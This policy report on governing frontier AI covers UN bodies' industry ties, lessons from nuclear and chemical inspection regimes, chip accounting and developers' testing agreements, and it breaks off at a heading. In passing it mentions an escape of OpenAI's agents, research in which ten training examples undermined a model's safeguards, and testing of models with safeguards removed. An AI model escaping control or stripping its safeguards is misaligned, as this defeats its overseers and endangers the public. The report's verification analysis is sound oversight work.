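The ITU is also responsible for the UN initiative with the most company executives. Its AI for Good Global Commission first met in Geneva on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, as co-chairs. IT Edge News' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General Launch AI for Good* lists 44 members, of whom 27 come from companies or investment funds, eight from national governments and six from international organisations. The other three represent a mobile industry association and two nonprofit groups.

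Anthropic's member is co-founder Jack Clark, while OpenAI and Meta have no member. The business members hardly form a bloc. They include Chamath Palihapitiya, who attacked Amodei's plan for pacing AI, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accused the leading labs of forming a cartel.

The AI for Good Global Commission meets once a year and issues calls to action. It can't make rules, which limits the harm its business majority could do. But according to its *Strategic Overview*, its subjects include how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development. Four of the members' employers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have billions of dollars at stake in that question. One of the Commission's three focus areas is the right level of intervention to make AI development responsible, so companies will also be discussing how much they should be regulated.

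In ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), more than 30 organisations and 11 individuals protested that the Commission seemed to have no meaningful representation of civil society or academia. They asked for independent seats, a permanent way to contribute expertise, and an explanation of how the Commission relates to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Sonia Livingstone, a professor who signed the letter and sits on the Scientific Panel, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from people harmed by AI.

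The AI for Good Global Commission has since changed its website, though not as the signatories wanted. At the end of June, its *About Us* page listed civil society among the groups the Commission brings together. By 19 August, the Commission had removed the mention of civil society and added that new commissioners would join and broaden the range of views. The edit may simply have made the page match the membership. The names of the new commissioners will be better evidence of how the ITU has responded.

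The Commission is modeled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, started in 2010 to promote internet access. A quarter of the world's people are still offline. That isn't the Broadband Commission's fault alone, since an advisory group can't lay cables, but it shows how little calls to action may achieve. The AI commissioners could do better by naming what their own companies will contribute and by what date.

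### Companies that stay away

Companies can have too little involvement as well as too much influence. Two days before Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council, Tony Oweke complained that technology companies ask for global action on safety but don't meaningfully show up at the UN. He had expected the calls for a slowdown to increase developers' engagement, and told Stokel-Walker that the companies now had a chance to help governments understand the technology. A chief executive's speech takes only an afternoon, so sending engineers to every drafting meeting on incident reports for a year would be a much better sign of commitment.

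Camelli and de Mooij want companies to take an active part in the Global Dialogue, but warn that smaller states could end up negotiating with firms whose technical advantages give them political influence. A sensible response would be to require any developer that wants to comment on a draft standard to send someone who can answer technical questions in public.

### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

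Companies have expert members on the Scientific Panel, but no votes of their own. The UN's open call for candidates, which ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, drew applicants from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. An American diplomat objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them, the Inquirer reported. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

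Most members of the UN's AI Panel are academics. The biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* also include employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank. None works for OpenAI or Anthropic. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies and doubts whether governments can protect the Panel from industry influence. Oweke writes that governments argued over how close the Panel should be to them, but broadly agreed that it should be independent of big technology companies.

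The rule that no more than two members may share an affiliation stops any one company from dominating. It doesn't limit the total number of members from industry, and would in principle allow 40 members from 20 companies. The UN General Assembly also requires candidates and sitting members to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but it doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures.

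Before the Assembly settled these rules, several groups asked for stricter ones. ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) called for concrete safeguards against corporate capture and state dominance. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* reports that campaigners wanted the Panel to consult industry but bar people with industry backing from membership. The European Union (2025) took that approach for its scientific panel on AI, whose experts should be independent of any AI provider.

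*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed that the experts who write the main report have no current ties to industry or government. Working groups of 15 to 20 people could each include up to three experts with industry ties, and a separate council of large developers, small firms and companies that use AI would meet the main experts at least three times a year. The paper argued that companies know the most about what AI can do and might share more of that knowledge if the meetings were regular.

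Their compromise would have kept the four company employees from helping to write the Panel's report, while still letting the Panel use their knowledge. But it's hard to identify conflicts of interest by job title. Silvio Savarese is both chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford, and plenty of academics receive grants or computing power from AI companies. Some interests aren't commercial. Yoshua Bengio helps lead LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, and could gain influence and funding if governments worry more about AI's risks.

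### The dispute over the Panel's independence

Two days after the Panel presented its preliminary report in July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report did not establish the Panel's independence. The report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth, but it did not give the amounts or any conditions, or publish the members' interests. The critics stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

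The critics also objected to the report's method. The Panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but it relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The report gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, without explaining how the Panel chose its priorities. It also presented a broad consensus where the critics wanted to see the disagreements.

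The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) anticipates part of this criticism by stating that the Panel had full discretion over the content, that members do not represent any government or organisation, and that nobody is expected to endorse every point. The UN adds that it does not review or approve the Panel's findings. These statements largely answer the critics' question about whether governments can edit the report line by line, as they do with the main summaries on climate change. They don't answer the questions about money or members' interests, because readers would need records of both to check that the Panel is independent.

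The members had some excuse. Governments set the working rules for the UN's climate and biodiversity panels but left this Panel's members to write their own, and they had only four months between their first meeting and the report. Their mandate also limits them to existing research, much of which comes from developers. They could still say for each important finding whether an independent group had confirmed it. The escape of OpenAI's agents later that month makes the focus on catastrophic risk easier to defend, but readers should be able to see how the Panel chose it.

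### Safeguards and what they cost

Publishing members' interests is the easiest safeguard. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Publication may put off some good candidates who value their privacy. It also achieves little unless someone acts on the declarations. For example, a Google DeepMind employee could help explain how evaluations work but leave the room when the Panel compares Google's safety record with its competitors'. The Panel would lose an informed voice in that discussion, though it could question the employee as a witness beforehand.

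Limits on company money are more expensive. Suppose a panel needs $5 million a year, caps company donations at 20 percent of its budget, and accepts no more than 5 percent from any one company. Companies could give at most $1 million in total and $250,000 each, so governments and foundations would have to find the other $4 million. The General Assembly sets no cap and encourages companies to support the Panel and the Dialogue, provided the contributions are made public. Tucker and colleagues recommend a common fund instead of donations tied to particular work, but donors often dislike such funds because they can't point to what their money bought.

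Separating technical advice from decisions works best when the question is technical. Engineers can estimate how often a test misses a dangerous capability, but deciding that one miss in a hundred is acceptable is a political choice, and so is setting a threshold that exempts half the industry. Keeping advice and decisions separate takes longer because officials have to learn enough to question the advice. A company expert can also present a policy choice as a technical one, so the advisers should give governments several options and the likely results of each.

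Publishing dissents lets readers see when a company's employee, or anyone else, disagreed with the majority. Morse and colleagues would let both industry and civil society councils add footnotes to the report if all their members agreed. A company could use a footnote to make a settled finding look doubtful, as some tobacco and oil companies did with unwelcome science. Requiring signatures and evidence for each dissent would discourage this without silencing an honest minority.

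Poorer countries also need money to take part. Travel funding currently relies on voluntary donations, and Finlay and Bogantes Zamora propose a dedicated trust fund like the one for the UN's climate panel. If 40 people each attended three meetings a year at $5,000 a trip, the fund would need $600,000 a year. Paying for people's time could easily cost more than the flights. Company employees are paid during a week of drafting, while a lecturer in Kampala may have to do the same work in the evenings. Unless the lecturer's time is also paid for, company employees will be able to do more of the writing.

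### Signs of capture that an outsider can check

The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report no matter how competent its authors are. A body therefore benefits from publishing records that could clear it of such allegations. Each sign below may have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
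|---|---|---|
| Most money comes from the companies under study | Accounts with each donor's amount and conditions | Governments would not pay |
| Members with company ties never step aside | Declarations of interest and meeting records | No discussion touched on their employers |
| A company's wording reappears in the final text | Submissions and successive drafts | The company's point was correct |
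| A subject that could cost companies money disappears | Early outlines and the final report | The evidence was too thin |
| Important findings rest only on developers' own tests | Footnotes | Nobody else had access |
| Staff leave for companies they dealt with | Public career profiles | Few other employers need their skills |
| No finding ever displeases a leading company | Company statements after each report | The body has studied only uncontroversial subjects |

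Several signs appearing together over two or three years would be hard to explain away. Civil society groups, universities and journalists could do most of this checking cheaply if the body publishes its drafts and accounts. The Scientific Panel's next annual report is due at the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. By then the Panel will have had more than a year to settle its procedures, so the short timetable will no longer be a good excuse if the amounts donors gave and members' interests are still missing.

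## How inspectors have worked with the nuclear, chemical and biological industries

A global body can be independent of company money and employees and still not know whether a developer keeps its promises. To find out, it needs *verification*, which means checking by someone other than the party that made the promise. Governments have tried to introduce verification at private plants in three industries whose products can also be used as weapons. Nuclear inspectors have worked since the 1960s and chemical inspectors since 1997. Talks on biological inspections collapsed in 2001, before an inspectorate was set up.

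### Nuclear safeguards, step by step

The IAEA promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. It calls these checks safeguards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. They work like this:

1. The state signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Power companies and fuel manufacturers don't sign it, so the state needs laws that oblige them to cooperate.
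2. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. The operator supplies the details, and the state has to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one.
3. The operator measures what enters and leaves each part of the plant, keeps records and regularly takes stock. The state sends the agency reports based on these records. According to IAEA (2015), the reports for 2014 contained almost a million entries.
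4. The agency attaches seals that show signs of tampering and installs cameras, so that it can tell if someone moves material between visits.
5. Inspectors visit, sometimes without warning. As Nuclear Engineering International describes, they count items such as fuel rods, measure them, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's books.
6. The agency weighs everything it knows about the country and draws a conclusion for the year, the final product of the cycle in IAEA's *Safeguards explained*. If it finds a serious breach, its board of 35 governments can report the country to the UN Security Council.

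IAEA (2014) put material accounting at the core of nuclear safeguards. Suppose part of a plant starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should then hold 550 kg. If the stocktake finds 545 kg, the plant has to explain the 5 kg difference.

Small gaps between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material are normal, because no scale is perfect. But a large plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with a 1 percent error could be off by 80 kg, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kg may be enough for a bomb. Seals and cameras help because they don't depend on weighing anything.

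According to IAEA training slides, inspectors aim to detect a diversion of nuclear material within one month if the material could go almost straight into a weapon, three months if it is in used fuel, and twelve months if it would need much more processing. Plants with the first kind of material therefore get the most visits.

Operators accept a good deal of disruption under this system, but routine inspectors may go only to "strategic points" through which nuclear material should flow, according to the IAEA. Companies that enrich uranium worried even about that, since a look at their centrifuges could help a competitor or a weapons programme. In the early 1980s, the countries that owned this technology reached a compromise with the inspectorates that let inspectors enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking. That gave operators time to cover sensitive equipment, but not to rearrange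 the pipes and hide the production of weapons-grade uranium.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Because inspectors were limited to declared material, Iraq was able to run part of a secret weapons programme at a site they visited regularly. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they checked the declared fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad but had no routine right to enter the other buildings there that housed the secret work. The accounts for the declared fuel gave them no reason for suspicion.

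NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, lists two more shocks from the same period. South Africa revealed that it had built and dismantled a secret nuclear arsenal, and North Korea failed to declare its nuclear activities properly and then refused to cooperate. The IAEA could fix some of the weaknesses under its existing agreements. It needed new legal authority to fix the rest, so its board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997, according to the agency.

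A country that accepts the Additional Protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, along with related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already there for another inspection. They can also swab surfaces elsewhere for traces of undeclared work. This extra access allows the agency to conclude that all of a country's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, not just the material the country declared.

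The Protocol is voluntary. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* counts 132 treaty members without nuclear weapons that had ratified a protocol by September 2021. Iran began to apply the Protocol in January 2016 but stopped in February 2021. A country can also expel inspectors, as North Korea did in 2009. Georgia Tech points out that once someone breaks the seals and removes the cameras, inspectors lose the unbroken record that gave them confidence. Even if they return, they can't easily reconstruct what happened while they were away.

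The IAEA's safeguards department had about 850 people in 2014. A tally from the American Nuclear Society, probably from the late 2010s, lists 1,314 facilities and other locations, 24,800 seals, 1,563 cameras and 3,011 field visits in a year. The regular safeguards budget was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s.

The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed, accept IAEA inspections only at civil sites they choose to offer. This is the most worrying feature of the system for anyone who wants "an IAEA for AI", because the United States and China, which build most frontier models, might well ask for the same privilege. If they got it, inspectors would spend their time in countries with little frontier development to inspect.

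### How the chemical industry helped to write its own inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans chemical weapons and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to check that countries comply. Its negotiators had a harder job than the nuclear negotiators in one respect, because ordinary factories use some of the same ingredients as weapons makers. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas.

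From 1988, governments asked companies to host trial inspections and sent the results to the negotiators in Geneva. In each trial, a team visited a working plant and tried to establish whether it was making anything forbidden. The company noted which questions threatened its trade secrets and how much the visit disrupted production. Before settling the treaty's text, the negotiators could therefore learn which records were useful and how long a visit needed to take.

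In September 1989, Australia brought officials and chemical companies from more than 60 countries together in Canberra. Industry representatives publicly supported a ban on chemical weapons and offered to help make it work. Their companies earned nothing from these weapons, so they had little to lose. They also needed to repair their reputation, because Iraq had used gas in its war with Iran and had bought ingredients and equipment abroad. Industry experts from the United States, Europe and Japan continued to advise the negotiators.

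American companies later helped to get the treaty through the US Senate, partly because of a trade rule. Three years after the treaty took effect, member countries could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals, the treaty's middle category of risk, with countries that hadn't joined. The American manufacturers' association warned that staying out could cost its member companies up to $600 million a year in exports. As with the ozone treaty, the risk of losing markets gave companies a reason to want their government to join.

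Industry's early involvement also led to some rules that are very lenient on companies. At plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals, which have large commercial uses, inspectors must give 120 hours' notice and normally leave within 24 hours. A company could remove a lot of evidence in five days, but the negotiators seem to have judged, reasonably, that nobody can quickly remove every trace of weapons production from a large plant.

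### Which plants get a visit

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals by danger and commercial use. A plant must declare its work with a chemical above one threshold, and inspectors may visit above a second, usually higher one. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a plant must declare more than one tonne a year of thiodiglycol, a chemical in the lower-risk part of Schedule 2, and is open to inspection above ten tonnes. The declaration threshold for the most dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals is one kilogram.

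The table combines the treaty's thresholds with the 2024 inspection record from OPCW (2025). The 100-gram figure for Schedule 1 comes from the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department. The last column divides the number of sites by the number of inspections that year.

| Category | Open to inspection above (per year) | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average wait at this pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
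| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | 100 grams in general | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2: some legitimate uses | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3: large commercial uses, such as phosgene | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other plants that make organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

The plants in the last row don't make any listed chemical, but inspectors visit them because many have versatile equipment that could be switched to making one. The OPCW chooses these plants and Schedule 3 plants by weighted random selection, so a company can't predict when it will be inspected.

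The treaty also limits how many of these two kinds of inspection a country must accept in a year. The limit is three plus 5 percent of the country's declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites must accept at most eight inspections, and one with 1,000 must accept at most 20. This spreads the burden, but it also means that inspectors can visit a smaller share of sites in the countries with the biggest industries.

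OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) counts 4,891 chemical industry inspections in more than 80 countries from 1997 to August 2025. Inspectors carried out 241 inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year during the worst of the pandemic, and 200 in 2024. The 2026 budget allows for 210. India (2025) objected to this figure and called for a return to 241, which governments have approved for 2027. India's request is a little surprising, since the country had itself hosted 383 inspections by June 2024, according to its National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

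The OPCW has about 500 staff. Its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification (OPCW, 2025). That allows less than about €158,000 for each of the 210 industry inspections, because the same money also pays for inspections of old and abandoned weapons. In November 2025, 32 governments were behind with their contributions.

The 200 industry inspections in 2024 ended with no recorded doubts about compliance. Eleven raised issues that needed more attention, and in 108 the inspectors asked for more information in the plant's declaration. They took and analysed samples at only six sites. Most visits are therefore closer to an audit than a forensic search. They do catch sloppy paperwork, which is common. In 567 of the 807 cases where two countries should have reported the same large shipment of chemicals, their reports disagreed.

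### Keeping trade secrets during an inspection

*Managed access* lets inspectors answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets rules for managed access during surprise inspections and applies them to some requests during routine visits. Before inspectors enter a room, the plant's operator may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, and log off computers. The operator may also ask inspectors to choose a random sample of buildings instead of searching them all, and may limit chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present.

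Suppose inspectors suspect that a company's chemical reactor is making an ingredient for nerve gas. They need to know what is in the reactor, but the company wants to keep secret the temperature and catalyst that make its process cheap. The company covers the gauges, and the inspectors take a sample. They can set their instrument to compare the sample with the OPCW's database and report only matches. Both sides get what they need unless the company covers so much that the inspectors can't reach an answer. If the company restricts access, its government must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance another way.

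Government escorts accompany the inspectors, and India's National Authority for the CWC lists protecting the plant's confidential information among their duties. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex, which OPCW publishes with the full text, adds rules for the inspectorate:

- Inspectors may request only what they need, and may not record unrelated things they happen to see.
- Their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance.
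- Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and their duty not to disclose secrets continues after that.
- Sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the plant.
- A government learns at least 30 days in advance that an employee will gain access to confidential information about its territory.

If an inspector leaks a secret anyway, the director-general can punish them and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity. But the OPCW is not liable, so a company might never recover its losses. The secrets an inspectorate holds also attract spies. In April 2018, Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby. *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) reports that in 2024 the OPCW moved its most sensitive data to a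 new secure environment and worked with more than 300 staff on security awareness.

### What chemical inspections can't do

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused country can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it. No country has used this right in the nearly thirty years since the convention took effect. Governments may fear retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The possibility of an inspection might still deter some cheating, but probably less so after such long disuse.

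Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. The OPCW verified their destruction, but inspectors could never confirm that the declaration was complete, and the OPCW later found that Syrian forces had continued to use chemical weapons. The system worked better than it had in Iraq before 1991 because inspectors exposed the deception, but they couldn't stop it, because a country with powerful allies on the Security Council has little to fear from a critical report.

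The United States weakened the system for itself in smaller ways. Its Senate ratified the treaty on condition that no sample would leave the country for analysis, and Congress allowed the president to refuse a surprise inspection on national security grounds. A home state can accept inspections in principle and keep the right to block particular ones.

### Why the biological talks collapsed

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly under cover of a civilian drug enterprise. Governments began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995 and had a draft of about 200 pages by the spring of 2001. Under the draft, countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new organisation would have visited some of them at random, clarified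 doubtful declarations, and investigated suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said that more changes would not help. The US government had three main objections. It thought the proposed visits would not catch a determined cheater, since a few people can grow dangerous microbes in a small room with ordinary equipment. It feared that visitors would learn about American defences against biological attack. And it thought companies could lose trade secrets. In December the United States also tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. In 2002 governments settled for annual meetings instead of the protocol.

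American drug companies had opposed routine visits for years. Their trade association, PhRMA, supported the ban on biological weapons and could accept investigations of a specific, serious suspicion. It objected to random visits partly because someone who steals a few cells of a valuable production strain may be able to grow as many more as they like, whereas a chemist who steals a gram of a drug still has to work out how to make it. Companies also feared that a visit would make customers suspect them of making weapons.

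In 1994, under an agreement between the United States, Britain and Russia, Russian officials visited sites belonging to the American drug company Pfizer, although Pfizer had no weapons programme. The visits added to other companies' reluctance to open their sites to inspectors.

Supporters of the protocol had good answers to concerns about trade secrets. Governments' trial visits to biological sites had suggested that managed access could protect companies there too. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration already visited American drug plants and saw far more of the production process than the protocol's visitors would have. The draft also left the host country considerable control over what visitors could see.

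Their answer on detection was weaker. They argued that visits didn't need to catch every cheater, because a country that must declare its sites and explain them to visitors has to hide its weapons work elsewhere, at extra cost and risk. That would make a large programme like the Soviet one harder to disguise, but it would do much less against a small one. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory from equipment it bought on the open market. The project supported the American claim that such plants are hard to detect, and also suggested why Washington didn't want visitors.

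Governments other than the United States were also obstacles. Russia wanted definitions and thresholds that many Western governments thought would create loopholes, while Iran and others wanted an end to export controls. These governments never had to defend their positions because the United States withdrew first. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby think governments are unlikely to strengthen the Convention soon. They want any later attempt to include declarations, visits and inspections like the chemical ones.

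### The cases side by side

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early industry involvement | Limited; governments owned or closely controlled most plants | Strong, with trial inspections and the Canberra conference | Companies took part but opposed routine visits | Developers call for common tests, but few details are settled |
| Main secret | Enrichment technology and plant designs | Process conditions | Production strains and how to grow them | Model weights and training methods |
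| Yearly cost | About €150 million for safeguards | €82.9 million for the whole OPCW | Almost nothing; a handful of staff support the Convention | Unknown |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight, with some error | Partly; plants report amounts but can switch products | Hardly; microbes multiply | Chips, yes; copies of a model, no |

Early cooperation with industry explains only part of the differences in the table. The chemical industry's help clearly mattered, but it was also easier to get, because chemical companies could let inspectors test for nerve agents without showing them what made their business profitable. Biological companies were less sure they could protect their secrets during inspections. Their inspectors also faced a technical difficulty that more meetings with industry could not have removed, which is that microbes reproduce.

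### What carries over to AI

Computer chips are the one part of AI that inspectors could treat almost like uranium. Belfield notes that each type of sensitive equipment on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, more than many steps of chip production have. Chips have serial numbers, so an inspector could count them and check a company's account of its computing.

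A data centre with 100,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed on average, does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, training a model with 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold for a frontier model, takes about 29 days. If the company says that its chips spent the whole year answering customers' questions, the inspector needs records that account for nearly all of that year, because a gap of 8 percent would be enough to hide one such training run. Inspectors at a plutonium plant face the same problem, since a small error in a very large total can conceal something dangerous.

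Belfield describes a method that resembles managed access. An auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run can't answer in time, so the auditor learns that someone is using it but nothing about the work. The method would need reliable hardware and a complete list of chips. Smuggling makes such a list difficult to compile. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an American case in which a network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. A register of declared chips would miss these, just as the IAEA's accounts missed Iraq's secret programme, so an AI inspectorate would need the right to inspect undeclared sites from the start.

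The chemical treaty's tiers would also be useful for AI. Inspectors could frequently visit the few developers at the frontier, and visit a random selection of the many companies that have large data centres but say they don't train frontier models. The OPCW spreads its industry inspectors over 5,072 sites, whereas the frontier tier would be small enough to watch closely. With ten developers, an agency with the OPCW's budget could spend more than €8 million a year on each, though good AI engineers would cost more than chemical inspectors.

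AI thresholds would have to change much faster than the chemical ones. OPCW members first changed their lists of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, and only in response to a nerve agent attack in England.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

If someone steals 5 kg of uranium from a plant, a good stocktake will show that it is missing. This method can't detect the copying of an AI model's weights, because the original stays in place, so no inspector could ever certify that all copies of a model remain in peaceful use.

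Models also change after an inspection, because developers update their products every few weeks and sometimes change the safeguards around a model without changing its weights. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, could serve part of the purpose of a nuclear seal. Changing a single number in the model would change the fingerprint, so an inspector could tell whether the model in use is the one that testers examined. But every legitimate update to the model would change the fingerprint too, so someone would have to decide quickly which updates need a new inspection. The fingerprint would also provide no information about copies elsewhere.

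Some dangerous changes to AI models need almost no computing power, so even tracking every chip would not reveal them. Gomes describes research in which ten training examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, undermined a model's safeguards. Gomes still wants an institution that plays a role like the IAEA's, with checks built into the chips themselves. But older chips would lack those checks and stay in use for years.

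Chip accounting can therefore help verify a limit on large training runs, and perhaps a pause, but it can't verify that a finished model is safe or that nobody is misusing it. On those questions, AI is more like biology than nuclear power. A few stolen files, like a few stolen cells, can be enough to reproduce the product, and small groups can do harm with equipment that nobody tracks. Developers could make nearly the same argument as PhRMA, and their home government might again agree.

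Managed access will be harder to arrange at an AI company than at a chemical plant, where trade secrets are usually separate from the hazards. In AI the two often overlap, because the training method affects both how well a model performs and whether it behaves safely. An inspector who can't see the training method may have to judge the model only by its behaviour in tests.

Trial inspections would be the easiest part of the chemical industry's experience to copy, and they wouldn't need a treaty. A willing developer could let a small international team spend a week in one of its data centres, comparing the chip count with power use and computing records. Afterwards the company would list what it had needed to hide, and the inspectors would list what they still couldn't determine. If the company could hide a practice training run from the inspectors, governments would learn that before they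 built an agency that relied on inspectors detecting such runs.

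## Arranging access to frontier models for testing

Counting chips can show roughly how much training a developer has done, but finding out what the finished model can do requires an *evaluation*, a structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards. Anyone can evaluate a public model by paying for ordinary access. Testing a model before release, or with its safeguards switched off, requires the developer's cooperation. The EU has had a legal power to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026, but most testing of this kind still depends on developers' voluntary agreements with American and British institutes.

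### The agreement

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements focus on national security, and the US government also uses them to follow international competition in AI. A health ministry in Ghana, for example, would probably want to test the same models for different things.

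The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023. Britain's AI minister told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI gets recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft has also agreed to give AISI early access.

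No British law requires a developer to share anything. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that AISI can no longer take that access for granted.

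In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in British AI policy. It also warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. However, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing in December because unilateral British rules might cut the country off from foreign technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

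A global body negotiating its own agreement should settle the details before testers get access to a model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that testers record a plan in advance, naming the exact version of the model, the question, the methods, the evidence they need and how long their access will last. The length of access matters because outside testers have complained of extremely short deadlines. The agreement should also say who pays, who may publish, and what the developer will do if the test finds a serious problem. Developers will probably resist that last commitment most, since it could delay a launch.

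### How deep the access goes

Access can range from a customer account to working on site at the developer's office. The table lists four levels of access, which testers can combine.

| Level of access | What testers can learn | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What any customer could get the model to do, including in languages the developer rarely tests | Very little |
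| A version with fewer safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | A leak could give criminals dangerous help |
| Records and internals | How the developer trained and tested the model, and what happens inside it as it works | Trade secrets and, if testers hold a copy, the weights |
| Talks with staff | Which problems the developer already knows about, and why it judged them acceptable | Embarrassment or legal trouble |

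Suppose a model refuses to help plan a cyberattack. With ordinary queries, a tester can't tell whether the model is unable to help or its safeguards stopped it. If a version without safeguards produces a working plan, the safeguards are the only protection, and the tester then has to find out how easily someone could get past them. NIST says that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards for this reason.

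AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes non-public tools and details of the companies' safeguards. The institutes used this access to find weaknesses that the companies could then fix. This free expert help is one reason the arrangements have lasted.

Kalkar and colleagues would also give testers records from the organisations that use a model, such as complaints and logs of how staff overrule it. The developer often doesn't have these records. For example, a hospital in Nairobi may know that a model misreads local drug names long before the developer does.

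Developers will refuse some requests. Under the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues, a company that objects would have to offer an alternative, much as a chemical plant does under managed access, and a neutral arbitrator would decide if the two sides couldn't agree. If information were still missing, the testers could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This is a good rule because otherwise a developer could improve its result by withholding information. But a voluntary scheme can't force a developer to accept the arbitrator, so the only sanction may be the testers' report of what was missing.

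### The secure site

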